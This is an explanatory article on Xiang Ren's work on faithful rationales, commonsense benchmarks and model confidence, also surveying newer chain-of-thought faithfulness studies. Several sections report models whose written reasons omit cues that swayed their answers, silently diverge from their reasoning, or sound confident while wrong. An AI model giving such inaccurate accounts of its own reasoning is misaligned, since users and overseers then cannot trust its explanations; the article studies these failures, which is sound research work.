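# Xiang Ren on explainable language processing, rationales and trustworthy language models

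## Who is Xiang Ren, and what makes an explanation faithful?

Xiang Ren, who also publishes as Sean Ren, is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC). He works on natural language processing, the study of how to get computers to interpret and produce human language. Tang (2026), in *USC at ICLR 2026*, lists him as associate professor of computer science, holder of the Andrew and Erna Viterbi early career chair and principal scientist at USC's Information Sciences Institute. He also directs USC's Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab.

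Ren earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In April 2022, according to the INK Lab, he became a part-time visiting research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, where he studied common sense in machines. In 2023 he and Tyler Zhou founded Sahara AI, which aims to credit and pay the people whose work goes into training AI, according to ETCentric's *AI Startup Co-Founded by USC Professor Raises New Funding* (2024). Ren introduced himself as Sahara AI's chief executive on *Tech Optimist Episode #47*, a podcast from Alumni Ventures, one of the company's investors.

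Ren says he wants to build language systems that handle many kinds of tasks, cost less to build and maintain, and have common sense. He also wants them to be transparent and reliable enough for users to trust, and his lab's research on explanations is part of that work.

### Two kinds of rationale

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In *Xiang Ren Honored as one of MIT Technology Review Innovators Under 35* (Ballon, 2024), Ren described such models as statistical models that compress a great deal of language and turn it back into coherent speech. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model produces an explanation in the same way it produced the answer. That explanation is not guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at the answer.

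Researchers call the reasons offered for a model's answer a rationale, and they distinguish two kinds. An extractive rationale consists of the words in the input marked as mattering most to the answer. If a model classifies a film review as negative, the rationale might be "dull" and "an hour too long". A free-text rationale gives the reasons in ordinary sentences and can include facts that aren't in the input.

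In the Commonsense Explanations dataset, people highlighted the supporting words in multiple-choice questions and also wrote out their reasoning for the same questions. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) included it among seven datasets for evaluating rationales but kept only the highlights. Much of the early work on measuring explanations, including *ERASER*, was about highlighted words.

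A chain of thought is a free-text rationale that the model writes step by step before its answer. Because the model writes its text in order, a rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first. A rationale written afterwards may still correctly describe what led to the answer.

### True, convincing, faithful, useful

A rationale can be good in at least four ways, and it can be good in one way but not another. The simplest is factual accuracy, or whether its statements are true. Another is plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Plausibility depends on the person as much as on the text, since a specialist will reject reasons that a newcomer accepts. A reader can judge both accuracy and plausibility without knowing anything about the model.

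Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. If a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but writes that the income was too low, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, even if the income was low. Human utility, the last of the four, is whether a rationale lets a person correctly answer a question they had got wrong.

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an INK Lab study that Ren co-authored, has a good example of how much these can differ. In the study, people read rationales that language models had written for a set of questions. One question was whether Al Capone, the Chicago gangster, could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The correct answer is yes. The model wrote that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888.

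Both dates are wrong. The Harlem Renaissance, a flowering of Black American literature and art, dates to the 1920s, and Capone was born in 1899. Yet Joshi and colleagues list this rationale as useful, a label they gave when most of their annotators answered wrongly at first and correctly after reading the rationale. This could happen because a reader who believes the dates will still correctly conclude that the works existed in Capone's lifetime.

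The same list includes an opposite case. Asked whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, a model wrote that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts and that Baldur is the god of light and peace. This is reasonably accurate as mythology. The correct answer was yes, but most annotators got it wrong even with the rationale, so the rationale counts as not useful.

We can't tell from the example whether the Capone rationale was faithful. The study used three models, and the table of examples doesn't include the name of the model that wrote this rationale or the answer it chose. Suppose the model answered yes. If it reached that answer from the wrong dates, the rationale is false but faithful. But it may instead have picked yes because questions of the form "could this person have..." usually had that answer in its training data, and then produced some dates because explanations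 of this sort tend to contain them. In that case, the same rationale would be unfaithful.

The model may even have answered no because it treated a movement from the 1600s as too remote from a man born in 1888, while human readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same two sentences. People's better performance after reading them is evidence about the people and the text, but finding out what happened in the model requires experiments on the model.

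### Two tests and what they can miss

One common test is to interfere with the rationale and watch the answer. For extractive rationales, DeYoung and colleagues turned this into a number that they call comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Here x is the input and r is the set of words marked as the rationale. The term m(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer given the whole input, and m(x without r) is the probability it assigns to the same answer after the marked words are deleted. If a model is 95% sure that a review is negative and only 40% sure after the deletion, the score is 0.55, and the words evidently mattered. If the model is still 94% sure, the score is 0.01. For a companion measure, sufficiency, the experimenter keeps only the marked words and checks whether they are enough to support the answer.

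A faithful rationale can still get a low comprehensiveness score. If a long review criticizes the film in ten places and the experimenter deletes the three that the model relied on, the other seven may still be enough for the model to predict a negative review. A high score can also be misleading, because text with words deleted looks unlike the training data, and the model's confidence may drop for that reason alone.

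For a free-text rationale, the equivalent is to edit the sentences. If a model had written the Capone rationale before answering, an experimenter could change "late 1600s" to "late 1900s" and let the model continue. A model that uses its own dates should now answer no. If it still answers yes, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer, such as knowing when Capone lived. If it switches to no, the sentence can evidently affect the answer. But the rationale may still be incomplete, because a hint elsewhere in the prompt could have influenced both the reasons and the answer without being mentioned. If the model gives its answer first, the experimenter learns nothing about that answer by editing the reasons afterwards.

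The other common test measures simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. The observer, who may be a person or a second model, sees the question and guesses what the first model answered, then guesses again after seeing the rationale. The score is how much the guesses improve. Joshi and colleagues describe human utility as measurable in a similar set-up, but utility requires the reader to give the correct answer, while simulatability requires the observer to match the model's answer even when it is wrong. If the model did answer no about Capone, a reader who says yes after seeing the dates has succeeded on utility and failed on simulatability.

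The easiest way to score well on simulatability is to state the answer in the rationale. A rationale that ends "so the answer is yes" lets any observer predict yes, however the model reached that answer. It would probably pass the editing test too, since a model that has just written those words will very likely go on to answer yes. Even if the rationale doesn't state the answer, an explanation made up to fit the answer may predict it as well as the true one would. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, because an observer who cannot follow it can't use it to predict the answer.

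Some designers try to avoid the measurement problem by building the model in two parts. The first part selects a snippet of the input, called a rationale, and the second receives only that snippet, so its answer cannot depend on the rest of the input. DeYoung and colleagues count such rationales as faithful by construction, though why the first part selected that snippet remains unknown. For all other rationales, they called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

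### Using explanations to correct a model

The lab was already using explanations in 2020 to repair models that flag hate speech. Brendan Kennedy and Xisen Jin led the study, *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), and Ren was one of its five authors. The explanations were importance scores for individual words, which are closely related to extractive rationales.

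They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The resulting classifiers were too sensitive to the names of social groups, such as "black", "muslim" and "homosexual". One flagged both a racist Gab post and a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans, each of which contained the word "black".

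To see how common this was, Kennedy and colleagues listed 25 group names from the words that a simpler classifier weighted most heavily, and collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing them. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every flagged article as a false alarm. The classifier trained on Gab flagged about 22% of the articles.

The correction relied on a method called sampling and occlusion. The algorithm hides a word and records how far the model's score for "hate", relative to its score for "not hate", changes as a result. It repeats this with the neighbouring words swapped for other likely ones, and takes the average. That gives the importance of the word on its own, apart from the company it happens to keep in one sentence. The researchers then trained the classifier to reduce this total:

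loss = classification loss + α × (sum of the squared importance scores of the group names)

The classification loss goes up when the model mislabels a post. The added term goes up when a group name by itself pushes the model towards either label, and α sets the weight of this term. Because the importance score averages over different neighbouring words, the model can still respond to a group name combined with hostile words around it.

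For comparison, the researchers also tried a cruder remedy, deleting the group names from the data. The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of newspaper articles that the model flags. For the Stormfront models, the team used 5,000 articles and a shorter list of ten names.

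| Training | F1, Gab | False alarms, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | False alarms, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

The heavier penalty more than halved the Gab model's false alarms. Deleting the names reduced them nearly as much, but that classifier caught only 60% of the hateful Gab posts, against 69% with the penalty. Kennedy and colleagues say that ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, which fits the lighter penalty better than the heavier one. The heavier penalty lowered the Gab model's F1 by about a point, although that is less than the variation between runs. The lighter penalty did not lower F1, but it removed only about a quarter of the model's false alarms.

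The importance scores moved as intended. In the ranking of words that pushed the Gab model towards "hate", "muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while "poisoned" rose by 357 and "infection" by 2,556. This is weak evidence by itself, because the training directly lowered the scores used in the ranking, and a word's score could fall while the model still relied on the word in a way the score doesn't capture. The classifier's behaviour also changed on the newspaper articles, which is better evidence because they were not in the training data.

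Some hate speech would also go undetected however the words were reweighted. Kennedy and colleagues cite a Gab post whose writer describes the criticism Donald Trump received for a crude insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was simply telling the truth. A reader has to connect two sentences and know some background to see the prejudice, and the corrected classifiers could not do this. A written explanation could spell out the connection where highlighted words would not, because free-text rationales can refer to things beyond the input, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

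## Can a model's written reasons be made faithful and useful?

A model can write a free-text rationale and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Two methods from Ren's lab, PINTO and SCOTT, are meant to prevent this through training. Peifeng Wang led the work on both, and Ren was the last author.

### PINTO: a rationale for every choice

In *PINTO*, by Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), a large model writes rationales and a small one uses them to answer multiple-choice questions that depend on knowledge the question doesn't state. One question asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and the choices are a shirt pocket, a calligrapher's hand, an inkwell, a desk drawer and a blotter.

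The large model is GPT-NeoX. The researchers keep its 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) frozen. They show the model seven worked examples, then the new question with one of the choices filled in as the answer, and it writes a short rationale for that choice. For the blotter, it might write that blotting paper absorbs ink well. It does the same for the other four choices. Nothing in the prompt indicates which choice is correct.

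Wang and colleagues wanted a rationale for every choice because a single rationale often reveals the answer, and the small model would then only have to read off the large model's answer. They assumed that GPT-NeoX would rarely generate accurate facts to support a wrong choice, so the better rationale would point to the right answer.

The small model is T5-base, with 220 million parameters. For each choice, it reads the question, the full list of choices and the rationale for that choice, and computes a score:

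score = average of log P(word), over the words of the choice

Here P(word) is the probability that the model assigns to each word of the choice, given the input and the choice's earlier words. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The choice with the highest probability is the answer.

If the researchers trained T5-base only to answer correctly, it could learn to ignore the rationales. Question sets often contain accidental patterns that link a question to its answer, and a model can exploit them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which they call counterfactual regularization. At each training step they also spoil the rationales, either by masking them so that the model can't see them or by replacing 30% of their words with random ones. For the spoiled versions, they soften the target:

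target = (1 − ε) × correct-answer target + ε × uniform target

With five choices, the correct-answer target gives 1 to the right choice and 0 to the rest, while the uniform target gives each choice 0.2. Mixing them with an illustrative ε of 0.1 gives the right answer 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and each wrong answer 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A model that puts 0.99 on the right answer and splits the remainder evenly has a loss of about 0.49, against 0.39 for one that matches the mixed target exactly. Training therefore pushes the model to be less confident when the rationale is missing or garbled.

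However, the softened target still favours the right answer. A model that matched it perfectly would give the same answers without the rationales as with them, only less confidently. The formula doesn't guarantee that the model's answers depend on the rationales, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

The table compares PINTO with a T5-base model given no rationales and with one given the same rationales but trained without the second loss ("ordinary training"). Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures faithfulness, with another model as the observer.

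| Dataset | Choices | Accuracy, no rationales | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS, ordinary training | LAS, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 58.68% | 59.48% | 61.67% | 18.75 | 24.22 |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 58.12% | 57.11% | 60.87% | 1.50 | 3.35 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 55.85% | 56.65% | 58.85% | 17.03 | 18.02 |
| QASC | 8 | 35.58% | 37.50% | 37.82% | 37.91 | 38.98 |

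The second loss raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.8 points. PINTO also did much better than GPT-NeoX writing a chain of thought and answering by itself, which got only 38.41% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3, a far larger model, reached 73.50% on that dataset, but its LAS was just 1.38. PINTO had the highest LAS on three of the datasets. On OpenBookQA, a rival method that sometimes hid the question during training had a LAS of 18.76.

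The researchers tested dependence more directly by giving the small model rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a randomly chosen different question, paired with the original answer choices. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 under ordinary training. PINTO therefore made the small model more dependent on the rationales, but the dependence looks modest, since the model kept most of its accuracy when the rationales were written for another question. Some of them may still have contained useful facts about the choices.

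None of this shows that a rationale describes how the large model works. In PINTO, GPT-NeoX argues for whichever choice it is given, including the four wrong ones out of five, and never picks an answer, so its text isn't a record of a decision. The rationale also doesn't fully explain the small model's choice. T5-base could choose the blotter because the rationale for it was good or because the other four were bad, and it could be responding to shared words rather than to the argument a reader sees.

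### SCOTT: training on altered rationales

In *SCOTT* (Self-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Distillation), a single model writes both the rationale and the answer. Distillation means training a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) began by checking 100 rationales from GPT-3 and found that 42 added nothing to the question and 37 didn't justify the answer. A student trained on such text may learn that rationales and answers have little to do with each other.

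The teacher, again GPT-NeoX, sees the question with its correct answer and writes a rationale one word at a time. Normally it would pick the likeliest next word. SCOTT adds a bonus for words that the correct answer makes more likely:

score = log P(word | right answer) + log [P(word | right answer) / P(word | wrong answer)]

One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the answer is no. Suppose, for illustration, that "fruit" has a probability of 0.20 whichever answer the teacher is given, so its score is −1.61. If "spine" has a probability of 0.12 given "no" but 0.03 given "yes", its score is −0.73, so the teacher writes "spine". With ordinary decoding, the teacher actually wrote that the back is not a fruit, while with the contrastive method it wrote a sentence about the spine supporting the body. Human judges said that 63% of the contrastive rationales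 supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones.

The student, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, learns to write a rationale and then answer. The researchers also have the teacher write a rationale for a wrong answer, then train the student to give that answer when it sees the rationale. This is a stronger intervention than PINTO's softened target. The same question has different correct outputs depending on the rationale, so a shortcut from question to answer no longer works. However, a label marks which kind of example the student is seeing, so the student could in principle learn to follow rationales only under the "counterfactual" label.

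Across four datasets, SCOTT's students had higher LAS scores than the baselines and about the same accuracy. When the researchers replaced half the words in the students' rationales with random ones, SCOTT's students lost more accuracy than a student trained on human-written rationales, which lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA. SCOTT's students also gained more from better rationales, so correcting their rationales is a way to correct their answers. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, apparently because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

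As with PINTO, these tests can't rule out that the model made up the rationale to fit an answer it had in effect already chosen.

### Do the rationales help people?

Brihi Joshi and Ziyi Liu led the lab's 2023 study of human utility, which included the Al Capone question. Five crowdworkers answered each question before and after reading a rationale from GPT-3 or one of two smaller T5 models, and Joshi and colleagues took the majority answer.

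| Label | Answer before | Answer after | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.83% | 15.26% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.00% | 54.88% |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.16% | 29.85% |

The "not useful" label covers both people who were right until the rationale misled them and people who were wrong all along. Without separating the two groups, we can't tell whether the rationales did more good than harm. On StrategyQA, the majority was right 65% of the time after reading the rationales. Before reading, it could have been right anywhere from 47% of the time, if the rationales misled nobody, to 82%, if every "not useful" rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one. The "useful" label may also overstate how much the rationales helped, because StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, and anyone who starts out wrong and changes their answer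 for any reason ends up right.

A further experiment suggests that some people were misled. Participants answered a related question before and after seeing the rationale for the original one. For instance, if the original question was whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, the related one might be whether the Kremlin is bigger. Useful rationales improved people's answers, while "not useful" ones often made them worse.

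A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to whether its rationales helped. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the association was 0.035 for StrategyQA and 0.022 for OpenBookQA. On StrategyQA, T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models, at 67%, but 44% of its rationales were not useful, compared with 26% for GPT-3, which was 60% accurate.

Because human studies are expensive, the team built an automatic substitute, GEN-U. Two small models answer the related questions, one with the original rationale and one without it. Each question scores −1 if the answer with the rationale is wrong, 1 if it is right only with the rationale, and 0 if it is right either way. GEN-U is the most common of these scores. Its association with human utility was 0.227, stronger than accuracy's but still weak.

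The researchers then used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large further. On StrategyQA, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.06% to 17.01%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.10% to 40.20%. However, the model's accuracy fell from 67.03% to 65.06%. The gains in usefulness were small, and GPT-3's rationales remained more useful without this training.

An explanation that helps one reader may not help another. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the lab, tested whether models can adapt explanations to a reader's education. The researchers assembled 13,392 "why" questions and asked GPT-4 to explain the answers at elementary, high-school and graduate level. Raters guessed the intended level of explanations for 400 of the questions and were right only about 50% of the time. They judged most of the explanations to be at high-school level. They were right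 79% of the time for explanations collected from the web, but this comparison covered only 40 questions, and the researchers had chosen each text to suit its level.

In a second experiment, adults with different levels of education said whether an explanation taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. They said this of GPT-4's explanations about 20% less often, in relative terms, than of the web texts. For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4 gave an explanation that was both informative and written for their level on only 19% of the questions. Unlike human utility, this measure relies on people's own reports and doesn't test whether they could answer a question better afterwards. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and simple prompts, so newer models may do better.

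### What newer tests have found

The models in PINTO and SCOTT are small and old by today's standards. Current reasoning models write long chains of thought, and researchers outside the lab have tested whether these are any more faithful.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran 7,186 problems on twelve open reasoning models and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. They first let a model answer normally. Then they planted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of its reasoning and let it continue. To count as faithful, a model had to meet three conditions:

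- In the normal run, its reasoning and its answer take the same position, or it explains the change.
- The same is true after the planting.
- The planted argument changes the position of either its later reasoning or its answer.

Most failures happened after the error was planted, and inconsistency in the normal runs was comparatively rare, so the 49.7% does not measure how often ordinary chains of thought misrepresent a model. A common failure was a silent correction, in which the model gave an answer that differed from its reasoning without identifying the mistake. The third condition is also questionable, because a model that openly points out the planted error and returns to its original position fails under the formal definition, even though most users would want it to do this.

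The proportion of faithful outputs ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Training seems to affect faithfulness. Adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples lowered the proportion from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Reinforcement learning in these models mostly rewards correct answers and proper formatting. Accuracy was again a poor guide to faithfulness. Han and colleagues found no significant link between the two after allowing for differences between models and tasks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also reports no consistent association between unfaithfulness and correct answers.

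How much a model relies on its chain of thought depends on how it was trained. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers eight models gave before and after writing a chain of thought. Distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's reasoning much as SCOTT's students do, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for models trained to follow instructions and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

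The same researchers also added misleading cues to the prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Some distilled models wrote chains of thought that never mentioned the cue but steadily raised their confidence in the answer it suggested. Reasoning models were often confident in that answer from the start, even when they later wrote that they had used the cue. A chain of thought can therefore influence an answer without mentioning the reason for it, or mention the reason without having much influence. This limits what PINTO and SCOTT can show, because corrupting a rationale and checking whether the answer changes tests only the rationale's influence.

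Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with planted cues wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected an answer, so leaving out the cue doesn't prove that the stated reasons played no part. In three small models, the usual test labelled at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought unfaithful. Other tests classified many of these as faithful, including more than half in some models.

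Their most direct evidence comes from moving a chain of thought from one prompt to another. A model had written it after seeing a hint, but without mentioning the hint. When they placed it under the same question without the hint, the probability of the hinted answer went up. The text therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not merely a justification added afterwards.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question, reasoning that if brevity caused the omissions, some samples would mention the hint. One model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, but the other two did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference in these small models. Brevity therefore explains some of the omissions much better than others.

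A model's written reasons can influence its answer and still leave out something the reader may need to know. Suppose a model switches to answer B because a professor prefers it, then writes a chemistry argument that really does push it further towards B. Someone relying on the answer would still want to know that the professor's preference prompted the switch. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

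PINTO leaves the written reasons to a frozen model, but a newer method trains the model that writes them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its chain of thought lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. They tested this on models with up to 235 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as PINTO's small model. When the change was adding or removing a cue, the second model's score for detecting the cue's influence rose by 35 points. For more general changes to the question, its accuracy at predicting the answer rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for it.

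## What have the group's tests shown about common sense and misplaced confidence?

A faithful rationale can still rest on a mistake about ordinary life. In 2019, Ren's lab began testing whether language models had the everyday knowledge that people rarely spell out. Ren later joined researchers elsewhere in studying related problems with long calculations and with answers that sound too confident.

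### Dogs and frisbees

Most tests of commonsense reasoning at the time were multiple-choice. Ren told Dawson, for *New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense* (2020), that a model can easily do well on these with enough training, because it only has to choose from four or five possible answers.

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) set a more open task. Bill Yuchen Lin, then Ren's doctoral student, led the work. A model receives three to five everyday concepts, such as *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw*, and must write a plausible sentence that uses them all. A person might write that a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it. Microsoft's UniLM wrote "Two dogs are throwing frisbees at each other."

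The dataset has 35,141 sets of concepts and 77,449 sentences. The researchers drew the concepts from captions of photographs and videos, which describe ordinary scenes, and used the captions as training examples. For the test they paid crowdworkers to write new sentences, since a model might already have been trained on the captions. No two concepts in a test concept set appear together in any training concept set. One test concept set contains *pear*, *basket*, *pick*, *put* and *tree*, but pears never appear in the training data, so a model has to rely on what it has learned about similar things, such as apples.

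The main score, SPICE, measures how closely the objects and relations in a model's sentence match those in human sentences. The best model, T5-Large, scored 28.86. When the researchers scored each human sentence against the others for the same concepts, the average was 52.43. Dawson reported earlier figures of 31.6% and 63.5%, from before the team added a fifth human sentence to each test set, and called them accuracy rates, but they are similarity scores. A sensible sentence gets a low score if it describes a scene nobody else thought of, which is why people scored only 52. The gap between T5 and people therefore doesn't measure how many of T5's sentences were absurd. SPICE is a better guide to which model is more sensible, because its ranking closely matched graduate students' judgements of plausibility.

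The team also used CommonGen models to help another model answer CommonsenseQA questions, much as PINTO later used rationales. A CommonGen model wrote a sentence for each answer choice, using words from the question and the choice. For a question about what people aim to do at work, T5 wrote a sentence for the wrong choice "wear hats" about people in hats aiming guns at each other on a construction site. At best, the added sentences raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.4%, but those from two weaker models lowered it.

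The lab's NumerSense test covers everyday numerical facts, such as how many legs a bird has (one model's top answer was four). In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the best model got 54% right, compared with 90% for people working from memory.

### Why text leaves out the obvious

Ren blames reporting bias, the tendency of text to leave out what everyone already knows. He told Ballon in February 2024 that people assume common sense is common, so they don't write it down in news articles or on social media. A model may be trained on thousands of sentences about throwing frisbees without any mention that dogs can't throw them.

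He described two ways to supply the missing common sense. The first is to state it in ordinary language, such as by telling a system that needs milk for pancakes to look in the kitchen, not the bedroom. This requires someone to foresee which obvious facts the system will need. The second is to train the model on so much text about everyday situations that it learns patterns, such as that milk is usually in the fridge. PINTO in effect combines the two, since a large model trained on a great deal of text writes out the relevant facts for a small one.

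Later CommonGen results suggest that the second method can help a lot. On a newer leaderboard from the USC INK Lab, GPT-4 Turbo rated GPT-4's sentences as good as or better than the human ones for 50.4% of the concept sets, where 50% would put a model level with people. On an overall score that also requires a model to use every concept, and in the right part of speech, GPT-4 got 45.1 and people got 48.6. GPT-4 Turbo may favour sentences from its own model family. GPT-4 was also larger than the 2020 models and its training included human feedback, so we can't credit the improvement to reading alone.

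The leaderboard's newest models date from 2023. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a large gain, with extra training on machine-written examples raising the overall score of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from 16.1 to 44.7. The 2020 results on CommonGen and NumerSense no longer describe leading models.

### Multiplication, puzzles and familiar pieces

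Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested models on problems with many steps, where a mistake in one step can spoil the rest. Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and Melanie Sclar led the study, and Ren was one of its 16 authors. They chose three tasks:

- Multiplying numbers of up to five digits.
- Logic puzzles in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine each resident's name, car and favourite sport.
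- Choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without taking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. A method called dynamic programming solves this by working out the best total for short stretches of the list and building up from there.

In early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. On all three tasks tested, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems got larger.

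To test whether lack of training explained this, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on fully worked solutions, and when they continued training long after its scores had levelled off. The extended training cost $50,000 for the version without worked solutions.

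Dziri and colleagues argue that the models were matching familiar pieces of a computation instead of carrying out the whole computation. To multiply 7 by 49, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Each intermediate result, with the steps that lead to it, is a piece that may have appeared in a model's training data. A model that had learned the general procedure shouldn't depend much on whether those particular pieces had appeared. But in multiplication and the list problem, the pieces of correctly solved problems had appeared in the training data far more often than the pieces of problems the model got wrong. This is a correlation, and the researchers had no access to the models' internal activity.

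The models also often got the first or last digits of a product right even when the full answer was wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can find it without doing the rest of the multiplication.

For four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size not included in the training examples, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written working that contained at least one error. In those cases the working can't be a full and faithful account of how the model reached the answer. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many of the products.

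They also give a mathematical argument for why long problems are hard. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then:

P(every step is right) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, ten steps all come out right about 90% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. For a chain in which each step uses the previous result, the researchers also allow a probability *c*, at each step, of getting back to the right value after a mistake. As the chain gets longer, the upper limit on the chance of a correct result approaches:

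c / (c + ε)

If ε is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, that limit is about 9%. If *c* is 0.09, it is 90%. So the argument implies failure only when recovery is rare, which is a reasonable assumption if a model can recover only by luck. Recovery should be more common when a model checks its own work or a separate program rejects bad steps. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning tools and methods for revising answers.

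Their 2023 scores no longer describe leading models. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The problems were new, so the models can't have copied the proofs whole, and an Olympiad proof requires many dependent steps to be right. Near-certain failure on long problems is therefore not a general limit of current systems.

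Why models fail on unfamiliar problems, when they do, is a separate question. A new proof can combine familiar techniques, as human proofs do, and it doesn't show that the model that wrote it would reliably apply a procedure to a problem of any size. To test the explanation in *Faith and Fate* on a current model, researchers would need to know what was in its training data. They could then compare problems of the same length that differ in how familiar their pieces are.

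### How people read a model's confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model warns that the answer may be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models gave such warnings and how people responded. Kaitlyn Zhou of Stanford University led the work, and Ren was one of the four authors.

The researchers asked nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions between June and November 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. The figure rose to 16% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when they asked the models to express their confidence. Across the prompts with these added instructions, 20% of answers had confident wording such as "I'm certain" and 14% had doubtful wording.

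Answers that expressed confidence, with phrases like "I'm certain," were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers that expressed doubt. The wording therefore carried some information about accuracy, but it couldn't be taken literally.

To find out how people read such phrases, the team showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an assistant called Marvin. Without seeing the answer, participants had to decide whether to rely on Marvin or look it up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident and about 10% of the time when it was doubtful. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on confident ones. Since 95% of the models' ordinary answers expressed neither certainty nor doubt, people would probably have taken most of them as confident.

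In a longer version, new groups saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, people made the right decision 97% of the time.

For another group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. People overrelied on it, accepting those wrong answers 73% of the time. Their decisions were right 76% of the time during the unreliable rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin's wording by then perfectly indicated whether it was right. People whose assistant was too doubtful did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage. But each group had only 25 people, all in the United States,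 and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

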